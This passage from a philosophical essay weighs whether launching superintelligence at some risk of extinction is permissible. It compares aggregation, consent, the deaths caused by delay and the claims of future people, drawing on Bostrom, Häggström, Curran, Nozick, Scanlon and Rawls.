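People have unequal stakes. Suppose again that success adds 20 years. At a 30% risk of extinction, a launch loses the 20-year-old 4 expected years and gains the 85-year-old 12. At a 50% risk, the 20-year-old loses 20 and the 85-year-old gains 7. If we compare only these two claims, launching is permissible up to a risk of about 38%, even though the 20-year-old is worse off at any risk above 25%. Limited aggregation would make a launch harder to justify between 25% and 38%, because both claims are serious and far more people have decades to lose than are over 80. Full aggregation would also count the larger number of young people.

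People may also have unequal access to the benefits. Bostrom's models assume that everyone gets the longer life, and his paper sets aside most questions about who would gain more from AI. Any risk is a pure loss for someone who would never receive the new medicine. If she has 40 years left, a 10% risk of death takes away 4 expected years. She can complain that others are gambling with her life for their own benefit. This is the separateness objection, and it applies even though everyone would die together. A credible guarantee of access would answer her complaint, so it is part of what would make the risk permissible.

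Finally, most of the people exposed to the risk would not have agreed to it. Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he proposes requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population. That would be much better than a decision by one company. But on Nozick's view, a majority cannot consent for the people who refuse. The majority could also consist mainly of people who expected to gain most.

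The surgery comparison supports Häggström on this point. A surgeon may offer a patient an operation with a high risk of death, but she may not perform it without his consent just because she has calculated that it would raise his life expectancy. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. Scanlon's distinction between choosing for oneself and choosing a principle for everyone applies here. An 85-year-old can have good reasons to accept the gamble, but they do not show that her neighbour must accept it too, because he can sensibly refuse.

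The neighbour's refusal doesn't settle the question either. The world must either launch or wait, just as the factory had to run or close, so we still have to compare what each of them stands to lose. The neighbour has a stronger claim if a delay will make the launch safer, because he loses little by waiting, and he and most others will still have the choice later. His claim is weaker if researchers have stopped making progress on safety.

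If ordinary AI tools could develop the cures, however, each patient could decide whether to take a risky treatment, and nobody would have to expose the whole world to a risk of death. Refusing superintelligence would then take much less away from the 85-year-old.

### The people who would die waiting

The argument from delay is more sympathetic than the argument from wealth. About 62 million people die each year before a successful launch, and most of them would like to live. If medicine after the launch could save them all immediately, a one-year delay would result in 62 million more deaths. If the delay also reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. The expected numbers of lives lost and saved are equal if the delay reduces the risk by a little under 0.8 points.

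This comparison probably favours haste too much, since new medicines take time to test and distribute, and not every death is preventable. It also counts each death during a year of delay as the loss of a whole life, though many of those who die are very old. But it leaves out the help that delay postpones for people who are in pain or poor. Even with these corrections, the interests of dying patients conflict with those of everyone else.

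Refusing to add up claims can favour the patients who need AI's cures over the people put at risk. Suppose a woman will die this year without a cure that AI would provide, and that delaying AI by a year would cut everyone else's risk of death by one percentage point. Compared one by one, her claim is far stronger than anyone else's. If her claim settled the matter, saving her would justify exposing eight billion people to an extra 1% risk of death, or 80 million expected deaths. An opponent of AI who rejects all adding up therefore cannot make the most obvious objection to haste, which is that far more people would be expected to die.

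Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) describes a similar conflict. A philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund research on AI security for a country of 100 million people. These people face a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe, which the research would halve. In expectation, the research would save 50 people, 40 more than the treatment. Curran argues that anyone sceptical of aggregation should choose the patients, because the research lowers each citizen's risk by only 1 in 2 million.

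She argues that limited aggregation doesn't help the citizens. She applies Voorhoeve's test to Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Most people would say that Harry must cross, even at a very small risk of being killed. A tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to a nearly certain death, and many such risks cannot together outweigh it.

The test gives a different answer when the risk is larger. Most people would probably allow Harry to stay where he was if crossing carried a 1% risk of death, since that is as dangerous as a serious operation. So an extra 1% risk to everyone else seems relevant to the claim of the woman who needs the cure, and eight billion such claims could together outweigh hers. It is unclear where the dividing line falls between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 100, but extinction risks as high as those in Bostrom's tables are well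 above it. Limited aggregation thus permits the objection that haste endangers too many people, provided that each faces a serious risk.

It also matters that the woman is asking for help, while the others are asking not to be put in danger. A doctor may not steal one patient's medicine to save another, and on Nozick's view a company may not expose people to extinction to rescue the sick. People who think endangering others is no worse than failing to save them will give this difference less weight, but they will usually also add up the claims, and so compare 62 million with 80 million.

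### Verdicts by view

Most of these philosophers developed their views for other cases, so the verdicts below are inferences. The first two columns assume that AI will certainly kill some people who have not agreed to the risk. The last column assumes a serious risk that AI will kill everyone, and that otherwise it will kill no one.

| View | Some die and others get richer | Some die and others are cured | Everyone may die together |
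|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Permits it if the total gain is large enough | Permits it if the cures and other gains outweigh the deaths | Permits it below some threshold, which may be very low if future people count |
| Rawls | Opposes institutions that leave the worst off to bear the danger | Depends on whether the worst off get the cures | Probably opposes a gamble that people could safely decline |
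| Nozick | Forbids it without consent | Forbids it without consent | Forbids it without everyone's consent, though he left catastrophes open |
| Taurek | Forbids it | Gives no weight to the number cured, and doesn't let a company choose whom to endanger | Depends on whether each person has reason to accept the policy |
| Scanlon, revised view | Forbids it if the gains are small for each person | May permit it if enough are saved, but killing is harder to justify | Depends on stakes, access and each person's reason to refuse |
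| Limited aggregation | Forbids it unless the gains are serious for those who get them | May permit it if enough are saved | Permits it if the serious gains outweigh the serious risks |

The entry for Rawls in the last column is the least certain. People behind the veil of ignorance would know that they might already be dying, which gives them a reason to take the risk. They would also know that a society with decent institutions offers most people a tolerable life without taking the risk, and Rawls thought they would not gamble such a life for more wealth. The case would be harder for him if superintelligence were the only way to relieve extreme poverty or disease.

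### Future people

Opponents of AI often point to the people who will never live if humanity dies out. Curran reports that Greaves and William MacAskill put the number of future people at 100 trillion on a very conservative estimate. On that figure, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives. Almost no benefit to people now alive could justify that loss, and Bostrom's thresholds would be far too high.

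That argument adds up the interests of different people, just as the net-benefit defence does. Anyone who rejects a company's appeal to total benefit because no single person receives that total must also ask whether any single future person has a strong claim against the company. Curran argues that future people usually have very weak claims to our help, because we can rarely do more than slightly improve each one's prospects. She assumes that future people can have claims just as living people do, setting aside the puzzle that our choices affect who will exist. Without that assumption their claims may be weaker still, since someone who never exists presumably has no complaint about not existing.

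In her view, the appeal to numbers fails even if we judge by outcomes. If each of the 100 million citizens ran a separate risk, Arthur could expect the research to prevent about 50 actual deaths, and ex post claims would support it. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone or nobody, so each citizen's complaint has to be discounted by the tiny chance that the catastrophe happens, and the ten patients' claims are again stronger.

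This is hard to accept as a general policy. If Arthur's successors made the same choice about two million countries with separate risks, always treating the ten patients would save 20 million people, while always funding the research would prevent, on average, one catastrophe that kills 100 million. Curran can reply that each choice must be justified to the people it affects, and that Arthur cannot tell the ten patients that anyone else is likely to die if he treats them. But families in the country where the catastrophe happened could ask why nobody had ever funded the research.

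Her argument also doesn't justify launching a dangerous system. She says the claims are weak because our efforts change the risk by only a tiny amount, however large the risk was to begin with. A launch with a 10% chance of extinction raises each living person's risk of death by ten percentage points, so each of them has a strong claim against it that doesn't depend on the interests of trillions of descendants.

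People alive today can also object to extinction for reasons that don't depend on totals. Curran criticizes arguments that appeal to doing good for future people, and leaves aside the reasons we may have for our own sakes. A parent wants her children to grow up, and a scientist may want others to finish her work. D'Alessandro cites Bernard Williams's suggestion that loyalty to humanity can justify resisting our own replacement, even by beings who understand impartial morality better than we do. Each of these reasons belongs to an individual, and anyone who launched an AI that risked everybody's death would have to answer it.
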